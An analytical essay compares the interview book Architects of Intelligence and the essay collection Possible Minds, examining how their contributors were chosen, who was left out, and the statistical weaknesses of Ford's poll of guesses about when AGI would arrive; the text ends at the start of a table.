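# What AI leaders said about AGI and its risks in Architects of Intelligence (2018) and Possible Minds (2019)

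## The two books and how they were made

In *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt Publishing, 2018), the futurist Martin Ford interviews 23 people, most of them researchers or company founders, about how artificial intelligence (AI) works, when machines might think as well as people do, and what could go wrong. Three months later, on 19 February 2019, Penguin Press published *Possible Minds*, a collection of 25 essays on AI that the literary agent John Brockman commissioned from scientists, philosophers, historians and others. Three people contributed to both books, so the two have 45 contributors in all.

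They were speaking and writing just before large language models changed the field. (A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. ChatGPT runs on one.)

### What the terms meant to Ford

Ford included a four-page glossary before the interviews for readers with no technical background. It is the best guide to what he had in mind when he asked his questions.

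Ford defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a true thinking machine" and treats the term as more or less synonymous with human-level AI. His examples all come from films and television, including HAL from *2001* and Mr. Data from *Star Trek*. He writes that each of these machines could pass the Turing test. A machine passes this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if a human judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation. The definition is loose because Ford does not specify which tasks an AGI must be able to do or how well it must do them. Conversation is also only one human ability, so a machine might pass the Turing test without having the general thinking ability of a human. Interviewees who gave Ford dates for AGI may therefore have been predicting different kinds of machine.

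The same glossary defines a superintelligence as a machine that exceeds the general intellectual ability of any human. Ford thought one would probably follow soon after AGI. More powerful hardware might be enough to produce it, but progress could be much faster if the machine designed smarter versions of itself, which would then do the same (he calls this a "recursive improvement cycle"). This possibility leads him to the alignment problem, or control problem, of how to make a capable machine pursue what people want. His introduction combines two worries under that name. A machine might escape human control, or it might make decisions that turn out badly for humanity, which could happen even without an escape. In the extreme, both worries involve existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

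Most of what the interviewees had built used deep learning, a kind of machine learning. In machine learning, a program learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which are many layers of simple units that loosely imitate neurons. During training, a procedure called backpropagation sends information back through the layers to adjust the units' settings, or weights, and over many rounds the network gets closer to the right answers.

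The network can learn in different ways. In supervised learning, people label the examples first. A developer who wants a program to recognize dogs feeds it many thousands of photographs marked "Dog" and a huge number marked "No Dog". Ford estimated that supervised learning accounted for perhaps 95 percent of practical applications in 2018, and he thought this explained the dominance of companies such as Google and Facebook, which had the data. In reinforcement learning, the program works by trial and error and gets a reward when it succeeds. It needs so many practice runs that developers used it mainly for games and for tasks that a computer can simulate at high speed. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, much as young children pick up a language by listening to their parents. Ford wrote that building a machine that could learn efficiently this way would probably be among the biggest events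 in AI so far.

The glossary has no entry for symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules. The omission is a little odd, because much of the book is an argument about whether the field was right to abandon that approach. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, describes it in his interview, telling Ford that classical AI "was purely symbolic, and there was no learning". It concentrated on how people reason in sequence and combine pieces of information, whereas neural networks start from perception and build upward. Ford asked him whether AGI would require a hybrid system, one that combines neural networks with symbolic or probabilistic methods. In his introduction, Ford sorts the interviewees roughly by how they would answer that question, with the people who built deep learning on one side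 and those who regarded it as "one tool in the toolbox" on the other.

### AI in 2018

The deep learning boom was six years old when Ford began his interviews. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's graduate students at the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network, and the large American and Chinese technology companies then invested heavily in the method. Ford writes that by 2018 deep learning was being used to recognize faces, translate between languages and look for cancer in medical images. AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. When Ford asked Bengio which projects were at the forefront of deep learning, Ford himself named AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, as the obvious one. AlphaZero had learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

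No large language model was in wide use at the time, and Ford's glossary does not mention them. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, five days before *Possible Minds* reached the shops and too late for the essayists to take account of it. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model wrote coherent paragraphs and could also answer questions, summarize and translate in a rudimentary way, without having been trained for these tasks. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared malicious uses, and released a much smaller one. Later that year, as OpenAI recorded in a follow-up, a developer named Adam King launched TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try the versions released by then.

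GPT-2 learned from unlabeled text, which made it a step toward the breakthrough Ford had described in his glossary a few months earlier. But it learned inefficiently, from 40 gigabytes of text, which is far more language than any child hears. GPT-2 succeeded a less capable model called GPT, so the approach was not new when the books came out, but the approach had not yet produced anything that a contributor would have felt obliged to discuss.

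Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, was puzzled by how often people referred to what AI "is" and what it "cannot do". Edge (2019), Brockman's online magazine, published his remarks as part of the *Possible Minds* project. He wrote that the new AI was less than ten years old and that such references were "dated almost before they are uttered". He considered the claim that AI does not know what it is talking about trivial if people meant the present, and said they had not defended it if they meant the next 30 years or so.

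### How Ford's interviews became a book

Ford, a writer on automation, had a computer engineering degree from the University of Michigan and a business degree from the University of California, Los Angeles, and had founded a software company in Silicon Valley. His earlier book *Rise of the Robots* (2015) won the Financial Times and McKinsey award for business book of the year. In it he argued that machines would take over nearly all routine work, in offices as well as factories, and that rising inequality and quite possibly unemployment would follow. Ford repeats this opinion in his introduction to the interviews, so readers know his own view when he asks about jobs. He also advised on a stock index of robotics and AI companies that the bank Société Générale had named after *Rise of the Robots*.

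Ben Renow-Clarke, an acquisitions editor at Packt, a publisher in Birmingham, England, proposed the idea for *Architects of Intelligence* to Ford in late 2017. Ford describes his part as mainly arranging and conducting the interviews, which he did between February and August 2018. Nearly all of them lasted at least an hour, and some were much longer. He recorded the conversations, and professionals transcribed them. The team at Packt then edited the transcripts for clarity and structured them, and each interviewee could revise and expand the edited text. Packt published the book in November 2018, with about 22 pages for each person.

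The conversations were open-ended, but Ford raised three subjects with everyone:

- **Jobs and the economy.** To go deeper here he added an interview with James Manyika, chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, which studies the effects of automation on work.
- **The path to AGI.** He asked what stood in the way and how long it might take. He also asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and the answers became a small poll at the back of the book.
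- **Risks.** These ranged from hacking and biased algorithms to autonomous weapons and the alignment problem.

Ford introduces the alignment problem as "much more futuristic and speculative" than the other dangers. He interviewed Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, to make sure that it got adequate and balanced coverage. Nearly everyone in the book comments on the problem because Ford brought it up, so the interviews are poor evidence of how often these researchers worried about it unprompted.

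Ford had "every confidence" that the printed words reflected what his interviewees thought, because the last step in the process gave each of them time to read and correct the text before publication. This seems right for their settled positions, and none of them can easily claim a misquotation or a slip of the tongue. But they could also remove anything they regretted saying, such as a doubt about their own research program or a frank remark about an employer. (Seven of the 23 had worked for Google or its parent company, or still did.) Some blunt remarks stayed in, though nobody outside the process can know how many more were in the recordings. When Ford pressed Bengio for a date for AGI, Bengio answered, "You won't be getting that from me". Bryan Johnson, the founder of the brain-interface company Kernel, accused Elon Musk of fear mongering about AI.

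The revisions also make it hard to date individual statements. A sentence in the book may come from a conversation in February 2018, or the interviewee may have added it in writing months later, and readers can't tell which from the text. A difference of a few months matters little for opinions about AGI, but it would matter to anyone tracing how an interviewee reacted to a particular result during that year.

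### How Brockman's essays became a book

Brockman had no scientific training. Born in 1941, he earned a business degree at Columbia and organized avant-garde film events in New York in the mid-1960s. According to Edge's *John Brockman*, a biography on his own website, the composer John Cage invited him to a series of dinners at that time and one evening gave him a copy of *Cybernetics* (1948) by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the study of self-regulating control in machines and animals. Brockman later spent two days reading and underlining the same copy with Stewart Brand, who was preparing the first *Whole Earth Catalog*.

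Brockman opened his literary agency in 1973 and built it into a leading agency for science books. He also ran a discussion group, the Reality Club, from 1981, and in 1997 he started the website Edge.org, where scientists present their ideas to one another and to the public. Many of the same people were involved in the agency and in these discussions. In a press profile, Edge's *The Éminence Grise*, Brockman calls his authors old friends and adds, "I've been their agent for decades."

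Brockman tells the story of *Possible Minds* in its introduction. In November 2025 the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives released an earlier version of the whole book, titled *Deep Thinking*, and the website Epstein Exposed hosts a machine-read copy (*Deep Thinking*, 2025). The printed text may differ in places. In this version Brockman writes that he did not read Wiener's second book on cybernetics, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), until the spring of 2016, although he owned a first edition. He was shocked by how much of the present Wiener had foreseen. That September he met some of the future contributors at a hotel in the small town of Washington, Connecticut. Over the next two years he arranged dinners and discussions in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a public event at London's City Hall.

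Edge thanks Bostrom, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, among others, for coming to these meetings. Ford interviewed all three, but none of them wrote an essay for Brockman. Edge later presented a conference in Morris, Connecticut, as a follow-up to the book, but dates it to 8 and 9 September 2018, five months before the book's publication and just after Ford had finished his interviews. Eleven of the fifteen speakers wrote for *Possible Minds*. Many of the essayists had therefore heard one another talk about AI, in some cases more than once, so agreement between their essays is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

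Wiener's 1950 book was the common prompt, and the publisher's description of Brockman's book opens with the warning that closes Wiener's, that "the choice of good and evil knocks at our door". But Brockman did not require contributors to discuss Wiener. He commissioned the essays "with or without references to Wiener", as he writes in the manuscript that Epstein Exposed hosts. He also asked contributors to think about the parable of the blind men and the elephant, and about Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird", which the subtitle, *Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI*, echoes. He wanted what he calls a mosaic of views. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of the essayists, hoped that Wiener would appear in the book as "the ghost at the banquet".

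The manuscript of *Possible Minds* runs to about 90,000 words, or fewer than 3,600 per author on average. The essays are at least as considered as revised interviews, since each writer chose the subject and the words. But no interviewer asked what a claim meant or pressed for a date. An essayist who does not mention AGI or its dangers may simply have preferred another topic. A refusal to answer in Ford's book is more informative, because Ford had asked about the subject directly.

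Brockman wrote a short introduction to each essay, mixing reminiscence with a summary. The one for Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is typical. In Epstein Exposed's copy, Brockman recalls visiting Lloyd and his teacher Heinz Pagels in Aspen in the summer of 1988, two weeks before Pagels died in a fall on a mountain that he and Lloyd were descending together. He also tells the reader that Lloyd's message about deep learning is that people should expect less of it, since robots "still can't tie their own shoes".

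## Who was asked and who was left out

Like Lloyd, most of the people Brockman chose had made their names in fields other than AI. Ford interviewed AI researchers almost exclusively. The computer scientists Rodney Brooks, Judea Pearl and Stuart Russell are the only people in both books. The table gives each contributor's main occupation and employer at the time.

| Occupation | *Architects of Intelligence* | *Possible Minds* |
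| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer scientists and roboticists at universities | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Cynthia Breazeal (MIT), Rodney Brooks (MIT, emeritus; Rethink Robotics), Barbara Grosz (Harvard), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford; Google), Judea Pearl (UCLA), Daniela Rus (MIT), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | Rodney Brooks, Anca Dragan (Berkeley), Judea Pearl, Alex Pentland (MIT), Stuart Russell |
| Researchers at companies and private institutes | Jeff Dean (Google), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI), Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Geoffrey Hinton (Google; Toronto), Ray Kurzweil (Google), Yann LeCun (Facebook; New York University) | None |
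| Founders, inventors and investors | Rana el Kaliouby (Affectiva), David Ferrucci (Elemental Cognition), Bryan Johnson (Kernel), Daphne Koller (insitro), Andrew Ng (Landing AI) | Chris Anderson (3DR), W. Daniel Hillis (University of Southern California), Jaan Tallinn (investor), Stephen Wolfram (Wolfram Research) |
| Psychologists and cognitive scientists | Gary Marcus (New York University), Joshua Tenenbaum (MIT) | Alison Gopnik (Berkeley), Tom Griffiths (Princeton), Steven Pinker (Harvard) |
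| Physicists | None | David Deutsch (Oxford), Neil Gershenfeld (MIT), Seth Lloyd (MIT), Max Tegmark (MIT), Frank Wilczek (MIT) |
| Biologists | None | George Church (Harvard), Venki Ramakrishnan (Medical Research Council, Cambridge) |
| Philosophers | Nick Bostrom (Oxford) | Daniel Dennett (Tufts) |
| Historians of science | None | George Dyson (independent), Peter Galison (Harvard), David Kaiser (MIT) |
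| Art historian and curator | None | Caroline Jones (MIT), Hans Ulrich Obrist (Serpentine Gallery, London) |
| Business research | James Manyika (McKinsey Global Institute) | None |

Some of these labels are debatable. Hillis and Koller could both go under computer science, and Kaiser is a professor of physics as well as of history. By a strict count, five of the 25 essayists were working AI researchers: Brooks, Dragan, Griffiths, Pearl and Russell. Tegmark is a sixth, since Brockman lists him as a physicist and AI researcher, and Pentland, who analyzes data on the behavior of whole societies, might be a seventh. By the same standard, 20 of Ford's 23 interviewees were AI researchers, all except Bostrom, Johnson and Manyika. Manyika had been a robotics researcher before he began studying work.

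*Possible Minds* includes no artists, although Jones and Obrist both write about art. The publisher advertised Brockman's contributors as scientific minds who had been thinking about AI "for most of their careers". That is true of Pearl and Russell, but it seems unlikely of Obrist, a gallery director, or Ramakrishnan, who won his Nobel Prize for work on the ribosome.

### How Ford chose

In his introduction to *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford admits that any list of the most influential people in a field is subjective, but argues that nearly anyone with a deep knowledge of AI would produce a list that "substantially overlaps" with his own. He does not report asking any experts for their lists, so this is a guess, and "substantially" could mean many different degrees of overlap.

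The interviewees in *Architects of Intelligence* were probably well chosen. Pearl already had the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and Bengio, Hinton and LeCun won it together four months after the book came out. Hinton and Hassabis each shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

But the rule favors people who are already famous, and many of the researchers who mattered most for large language models were younger and less well known. Ford interviewed Hinton but not Ilya Sutskever, one of the graduate students behind Hinton's 2012 contest win, who by 2018 was chief scientist of OpenAI. Neither book includes any of the eight Google researchers who introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, in 2017. Ford did interview Dean, who by then ran AI research at Google.

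Ford counts seven interviewees with past or present ties to Google or its parent, Alphabet, and says they make the "outsized influence of Google" obvious. He doesn't name them, but they are almost certainly Dean, Hassabis, Hinton, Kurzweil and Li, who worked there when he began his interviews, and Koller and Ng, who had worked there earlier. Brockman's contributor list shows none of the 25 essayists holding a post at Google or Alphabet.

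Nineteen of Ford's 23 interviewees worked in the United States, and more than half of those 19 came from other countries, including China, Egypt, Israel and Romania. Ford takes this as evidence of how much American technology owes to skilled immigrants. The other four worked in Canada (Bengio and Hinton) and Britain (Bostrom and Hassabis). Of Brockman's 25 contributors, 21 worked in the United States, three in Britain, and one, Jaan Tallinn, in Estonia.

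Six of Ford's 23 interviewees are women, or about a quarter. He compares this with a study that found that women made up about 12 percent of leading machine learning researchers. Three of the 25 contributors to *Possible Minds* are women (Dragan, Gopnik and Jones), or 12 percent. The shortage of women in computer science can't explain that figure, because most of the essayists came from other fields.

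The split over deep learning probably matters more for what the book contains. Ford places Bengio, Dean, Hassabis, Hinton, LeCun, Li and Ng at the forefront of the method. He calls the others generally agnostics or critics, so perhaps two thirds of the interviewees stood outside the approach that had produced most of the recent advances. Ford had good reason to include them, since interviews with only seven like-minded people would have been dull and one-sided. But the balance of opinion in the book on whether deep learning could lead to AGI partly reflects whom he invited, as do the dates in his poll.

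### How Brockman chose

None of Ford's seven wrote for Brockman, which is a little strange given what Brockman said he wanted. The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung ran a series of the essays in 2019, introduced by Kreye's *The Overdue Debate* (2019) and an adapted version of Brockman's introduction. In that introduction, Brockman proposes to identify the leading members of the AI mainstream "along with the dissidents" and says he wants his contributors to challenge "the prevailing digital AI narrative". *Possible Minds* contains plenty of challenge, but its accounts of what the people building neural networks believed come mostly from people who did other work.

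Brockman chose largely from people he knew. In the manuscript on Epstein Exposed, he names twelve researchers in AI and the science of complexity with whom he had worked since the 1980s. Four of them, Brooks, Hillis, Pearl and Russell, wrote essays for Possible Minds. These four include all three contributors whom Ford also interviewed, so even the contributors who best fit Ford's rule were people Brockman had worked with.

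The list also reflects Brockman's work as a literary agent. His page on Edge has a short biography of each of the 25 essayists, and all but Dragan's and Tallinn's mention a book the person has written. This doesn't prove that the other 23 were his clients, and some had academic distinctions that would have justified an invitation anyway. But an agent for science books works with scientists who write for the public, and he will think of them first. Researchers who publish only technical papers would have had less chance of meeting him.

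BuzzFeed News counted more than 900 contributors on the Edge website, 80 percent of them men. Women made up an even smaller share of the contributors to *Possible Minds*, which came out of that group.

Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* thanks 52 people for taking part in the meetings, dinners and events that led up to the conference. All 25 essayists are among them, so none was a complete outsider. The other 27 include the musicians Brian Eno and Chrissie Hynde, the film director Terry Gilliam, the novelist Ian McEwan and the philosopher David Chalmers. The list doesn't show that attendance led to anyone being invited to write, since some essayists may have come to the dinners because they had already agreed to contribute.

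Location helped determine who was asked. Eleven of the 25 had posts at MIT or Harvard, which are a couple of miles apart, and Brockman held several of his events there. Kreye went to one of the dinners in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and wrote that it felt like a great reunion, "hugs and gossip included". He meant this as praise, and he was struck by how well the scientists and humanists there already knew one another.

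BuzzFeed News reviewed the Edge Foundation's tax filings for 2001 to 2017 and found that it received nearly $857,000 in donations, including $638,000 from foundations associated with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Book contracts brought in about $1.48 million more. Epstein's last recorded donation was in 2015, the year before Brockman held the first meeting for *Possible Minds*.

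### Were they heads of laboratories?

Anyone who wants to know what the heads of AI laboratories believed in 2018 will get some help from Ford and very little from Brockman. Hassabis is the best case. He ran DeepMind, which Ford calls the largest and best funded effort aimed specifically at AGI. Several other interviewees ran, or had recently run, large research organizations with broader aims:

- LeCun had founded Facebook's AI research laboratory and was now the company's chief AI scientist.
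- Dean was in charge of AI research at Google.
- Bengio was scientific director of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms.
- Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, where one project tried to give computers common sense.

Ford also singled out Ferrucci and Kurzweil, along with Hassabis, for what they told him about the path to AGI. Ferrucci had led the team behind IBM's Watson and hoped to reach more general intelligence through language understanding at his start-up, Elemental Cognition. Kurzweil directed a language project at Google. So Ford did talk to people who thought language was a promising route, though neither ran anything on the scale of DeepMind.

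Many of the academics also had company jobs, and Ford didn't hide this. *When Will Science Achieve AI*, his magazine article about the interviews, lists Li's employers as Stanford and Google. At least 13 of the 23 interviewees worked for a company or ran one. This makes the book a better guide to the industry than interviews with professors alone would have been, but many of the people judging the industry's prospects and dangers had a stake in it.

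*Possible Minds* included no head of an industrial AI laboratory. Among its contributors, Pearl and Pentland directed laboratories at their universities, and Brooks had once directed MIT's AI laboratory.

Perhaps half a dozen of the 45 contributors were "lab heads." Only Hassabis clearly qualifies if the term means people who ran an organization whose declared purpose was to build AGI.

### Who was missing

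The most serious omission is OpenAI, which had been trying to build AGI since 2015. Neither book includes anyone from the company. People in the field already knew of OpenAI. Bengio named it twice when Ford asked him about promising research, and Selinger's *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* (2019) quotes Tallinn crediting DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain with producing the first technical papers on AI safety. Several of Anthropic's 2021 founders were also working at OpenAI in 2018, so the books lack early interviews with the future leaders of two major AI companies.

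None of the 45 contributors to the two books worked in China; they all worked in the United States, Britain, Canada or Estonia. Ford knew that Baidu and Tencent were investing heavily in deep learning, and he set out to ask whether China might take the lead in an AI arms race. He could ask Li, who was born in China, and Ng, who had run Baidu's AI research until 2017. Both had useful experience, but neither could speak as a researcher working inside the Chinese system.

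The researchers who first measured bias in AI systems are absent too. In February 2018, the month Ford began his interviews, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Ford took bias seriously, and many of his interviewees stressed the problem. Several thought AI might eventually help to reduce discrimination. But they were commenting on other people's findings. Buolamwini would have been easy to reach, since she worked at the MIT Media Lab, as did Breazeal and Pentland.

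The last obvious gap is safety researchers who worked outside universities. Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark, who worried most publicly about superintelligence, all had university posts. Tallinn did not, but he was an investor who supported safety research. Brockman's introduction mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the independent Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the people who had issued dire warnings about AI. But Yudkowsky wrote no essay and is not among the 52 people whom Edge thanks. Neither book includes anyone who worked full time on safety at OpenAI or DeepMind. The case for taking the danger seriously therefore came mainly from a philosopher, a physicist, an investor and the co-author of the standard AI textbook, none of whom had a day-to-day job testing the newest systems at a company.

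Neither editor explains these gaps. Ford acknowledges in general terms that many other people were making critical contributions to AI. Brockman writes that he commissioned essays from a wide range of people and that "in the end, 25 people wrote essays", which suggests he had asked more than 25. Neither lists the people who declined. Someone at OpenAI may have turned Ford down, or he may never have asked anyone there.

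Ford explains that he added Bostrom to cover the alignment problem and Manyika to cover jobs, so he was willing to go beyond his list of famous researchers when he thought a subject needed it. He evidently didn't think bias or China needed it, which was a judgment about which subjects mattered, even if he never described it that way.

### What the reviewers thought of the choice

Kelsey Piper reviewed both books together for Vox on 2 March 2019, and Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019) reproduces the opening of her review. She wrote that many of these researchers had "laid the very foundations of the field's triumphs today". This is a fair description of Ford's interviewees, but it fits Brockman's contributors much less well, since only a handful of them had done any AI research.

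Mind Matters (2019) quotes a later passage in which Piper is astonished that the experts agree on which questions are important but on almost nothing else, "even basic definitions". Some of the disagreement arose because Ford and Brockman both wanted a range of views and Brockman looked for dissidents. But Piper points to surveys in which experts' estimates for the arrival of general AI ran from 20 years to two centuries, so the editors' choice of contributors does not fully explain it. Mind Matters, which doubts that machines can have minds, called Brockman's contributors "a more eclectic mix" than Ford's.

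The technology journalist Kenneth Cukier liked the range of *Possible Minds*, calling it "a fascinating map of AI's likely future" in Foreign Affairs' *Ready for Robots?* (2019). But he found almost nothing in it on how to weigh privacy against performance, although AI systems work better with more personal data. He also thought that many essayists praised transparency without addressing its drawbacks. He gave the example of a system that nobody can explain but that raises the accuracy of a test for a fatal disease from 90 to 91 percent. Refusing to use it would mean one more wrong result for every hundred patients. Hospitals and regulators have to make such choices, and Brockman had not invited anyone who made them for a living.

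Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was the harshest of the three. Writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he supposed that Brockman had picked people whose accolades made them household names, or nearly so, in their fields. He regretted that Brockman had not made political economy a priority in his selection. He thought the essayists hurried past the ambitions of large companies. Tallinn, for instance, dismissed the usual debate about unemployment and biased algorithms as "stunningly parochial". Selinger also disliked the decision to give the last chapter to Wolfram, who expected people mostly to go along with what AIs suggest because the advice would be better than their own. Selinger objected that big technology companies would love customers who deferred to them like that.

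Selinger is right about the contributors, since neither book includes an economist, a lawyer or a regulator. His criticism of the essays is weaker, because several of them discuss corporate power. Selinger himself credits Brooks with attacking Silicon Valley companies for using terms-of-use contracts to strip people of their privacy. Hillis compares corporations to superintelligences whose goals can drift away from their creators', and Tallinn describes big corporations as nonhuman machines with interests of their own. Selinger objects that Tallinn never considers how anyone might limit that power.

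Inviting more people from the companies might not have satisfied him. Ford interviewed many of them, and they knew far more about their employers' plans than Brockman's essayists did, but they had more reason to be tactful and could edit the transcript. Brockman could probably have found willing critics or insiders if he had wanted them. According to Kreye, Brockman's dinner guests had included the founders of Google, Amazon and Facebook when their companies were still start-ups.

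## The poll of eighteen guesses about when AGI would arrive

Ford asked everyone he interviewed when they expected AGI, and 18 of the 23 gave him a year. The answers take up less than a page at the back of *Architects of Intelligence*, but two news sites featured them prominently in stories about the book the week it came out.

### The question and the answers

Ford words the question differently in two places. In the introduction, on page 6, he gives it as "What year do you think human-level AI might be achieved" and adds the condition "with a 50 percent probability". Above the results, on page 528 of the Packt Publishing edition, he writes that he asked each person for a "best guess" at the year by which the chance that AGI exists would be "at least" 50 percent.

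Ford evidently wanted each person's 50 percent year, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist. But his wording can be read in other ways. A "best guess" is usually the single most likely year. Someone who thinks 2040 is the most likely year, but sees a good chance that the work will take a century, has a 50 percent year well after 2040. "At least" allows any later date, so a person whose 50 percent year was 2050 could truthfully have said 2200, though probably nobody was that literal. It is also unclear whether Ford used either wording every time. In the printed interview with Bengio, he asks "What's the timescale for AGI?" and requests a best guess, without mentioning a probability.

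These are the answers he got:

| Year | Years from 2018 | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | 11 | 1 (Ray Kurzweil) |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 (Rodney Brooks) |

Only Kurzweil and Brooks were willing to go on the record. Kurzweil had been giving 2029 in public for years, so he at least didn't make up his answer on the spot. Ford doesn't identify the other 16, or the five who declined to guess despite what he calls his "best persuasive efforts". Readers can't work out who those five were from the interviews, because someone who refused to name a year for publication may still have given Ford one privately.

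### The arithmetic

Each guess was the year by which the respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving. Ford's printed average is 2099, about 81 years after 2018, and the median is 2093. Four people named years no later than 2040. The other 14 named 2068 or later, at least half a century away, and seven of them named years at least a century away.

The dates are less exact than they look. Thirteen of the 18 guesses fall a multiple of ten years after 2018, so an answer printed as 2068 or 2118 was probably just "fifty years" or "a hundred years", which Ford added to 2018. Three more (2040, 2080 and 2200) are round calendar years, which leaves only 2029 and 2036. People who answer in fifties and hundreds are giving rough estimates, so the last digit of the 2099 average isn't meaningful.

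A few answers also strongly affect the mean. The four latest contribute 652 of the 1,465 years, or 45 percent. Without Brooks the mean falls to 2093, and without Kurzweil it rises to 2104. If the 18 had been a random sample of experts, the 95 percent margin of error on the mean would be about 26 years in each direction. Ford picked them by hand, so that margin understates the uncertainty about AI researchers in general.

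Five others declined to guess. If all five had named early dates, the median of the 23 answers would be 2068, and if all had named late ones, it would be 2118. Ford reports that many people were reluctant because they didn't know how many hurdles lay ahead, which is a reason for wide uncertainty rather than for an early or late date.

Inviting different people would have changed the results about as much. If Ford had added five researchers from OpenAI, where he interviewed nobody, and all five had said 2030, the mean would have dropped to about 2084 and the median to 2068. The median would have moved further than the mean because the answers in the middle of Ford's list are so far apart. Adding extreme answers usually shifts a median less than a mean.

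The poll gives stronger support to the claim that most of the group expected a long wait. Even if the five who declined to guess had all said 2030, 14 of the 23 would still have named 2068 or later.

### What an average of midpoints means

Each answer is the year by which one person thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. A person who said 2068 may have been nearly sure that AGI would come in the 2060s, or may have seen a 10% chance of it by 2025 and a 10% chance that it would take 500 years. Ford asked for only one number, so we can't tell how sure each person was.

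Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which they asked each expert for the years by which AGI had a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent chance of arriving. (Ford later interviewed Bostrom.) The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Ford's poll did not include a 10 percent year, which is arguably the most useful for anyone who wants to prepare for AGI.

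Another problem is that the average of the midpoints can differ from the date by which the group as a whole gives AGI a 50 percent chance of having arrived. Suppose a group has two members. One is certain that AGI will arrive between 2020 and 2040 and considers every year in that range equally likely, so her midpoint is 2030. The other spreads his probability evenly between 2100 and 2300, so his midpoint is 2200. The average of their midpoints is 2115. If we average their probabilities instead, the group reaches 50 percent in 2040, 75 years earlier, because she is then at 100 percent and he is still at zero.

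Real experts are less extreme than this, and the difference could be small or in the opposite direction. Measuring it requires each person's full probability distribution. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) estimated these distributions for machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 by fitting a curve to three data points from each respondent. The average of the curves reached 50 percent after 45 years, or in about 2061. Readers could easily mistake Ford's 2099 for a pooled probability of this kind.

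### How the definition and the setting may have affected the answers

Ford's definition relied on fictional machines such as Mr. Data and on the Turing test. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), the web page Ford cites for other polls, warns that people sometimes take "Turing test capable" to mean only able to hold a normal conversation, which is much less than Mr. Data can do.

Even carefully defined questions can get very different answers when the wording changes. Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. The pooled forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations, although occupations consist of tasks and the two questions ought to get similar answers. Two of Ford's interviewees could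 therefore have agreed about the future of AI and still given him dates many decades apart.

Müller and Bostrom's experts filled in an online form, whereas Ford asked for his experts' guesses in conversation and tried to persuade those who were reluctant. *This is when AI's top researchers think artificial general intelligence will be achieved* (Vincent, 2018), an article in The Verge, quotes Ford on this reluctance. He thought that the people who chose shorter time frames were "probably concerned about being held to it". If so, the same worry may have pushed some answers later, since a researcher who guesses 2168 won't live to be proved wrong. Anonymity in print would have weakened this effect but not removed it, because Ford still knew who had given each answer.

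Talking about obstacles first may also have influenced the guesses. Müller and Bostrom put a question about promising research approaches before the one about dates so that people would think about what building such a machine involves. Ford's interviewees had often just explained what AI could not yet do when he asked for a date. Bengio, for example, had described progress as climbing a hill and seeing more hills behind it before Ford asked him how many hills there were. This order seems more likely to lead to late dates than early ones, although nobody has tested it on Ford's questions.

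Russell expected AGI to need breakthroughs, and he felt it was "quite futile" to put a number on when they would come. As an example, he told Ford about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said on 11 September 1933 that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. In Russell's telling, Leo Szilard read the speech, was annoyed by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction about 16 hours after Rutherford gave it. The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong about a breakthrough, but not that experts have no information at all. Grace and colleagues point out that long-term progress in many fields, including computer hardware, has been quite regular even though single discoveries are unpredictable.

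### Other surveys of the time

Ford calls his average "quite pessimistic compared with other surveys", most of which, he writes, cluster between 2040 and 2050. Three more surveys are close enough in date and design to help check his comparison. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used Müller and Bostrom's definition and surveyed authors from AI conferences, robotics experts, and readers of the news website The Conversation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people recruited at AI conferences in July and August 2018, while Ford was finishing his interviews. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from two machine learning conferences, mostly in the autumn of 2019.

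| Survey | Replies | What machines must be able to do | 50 percent year |
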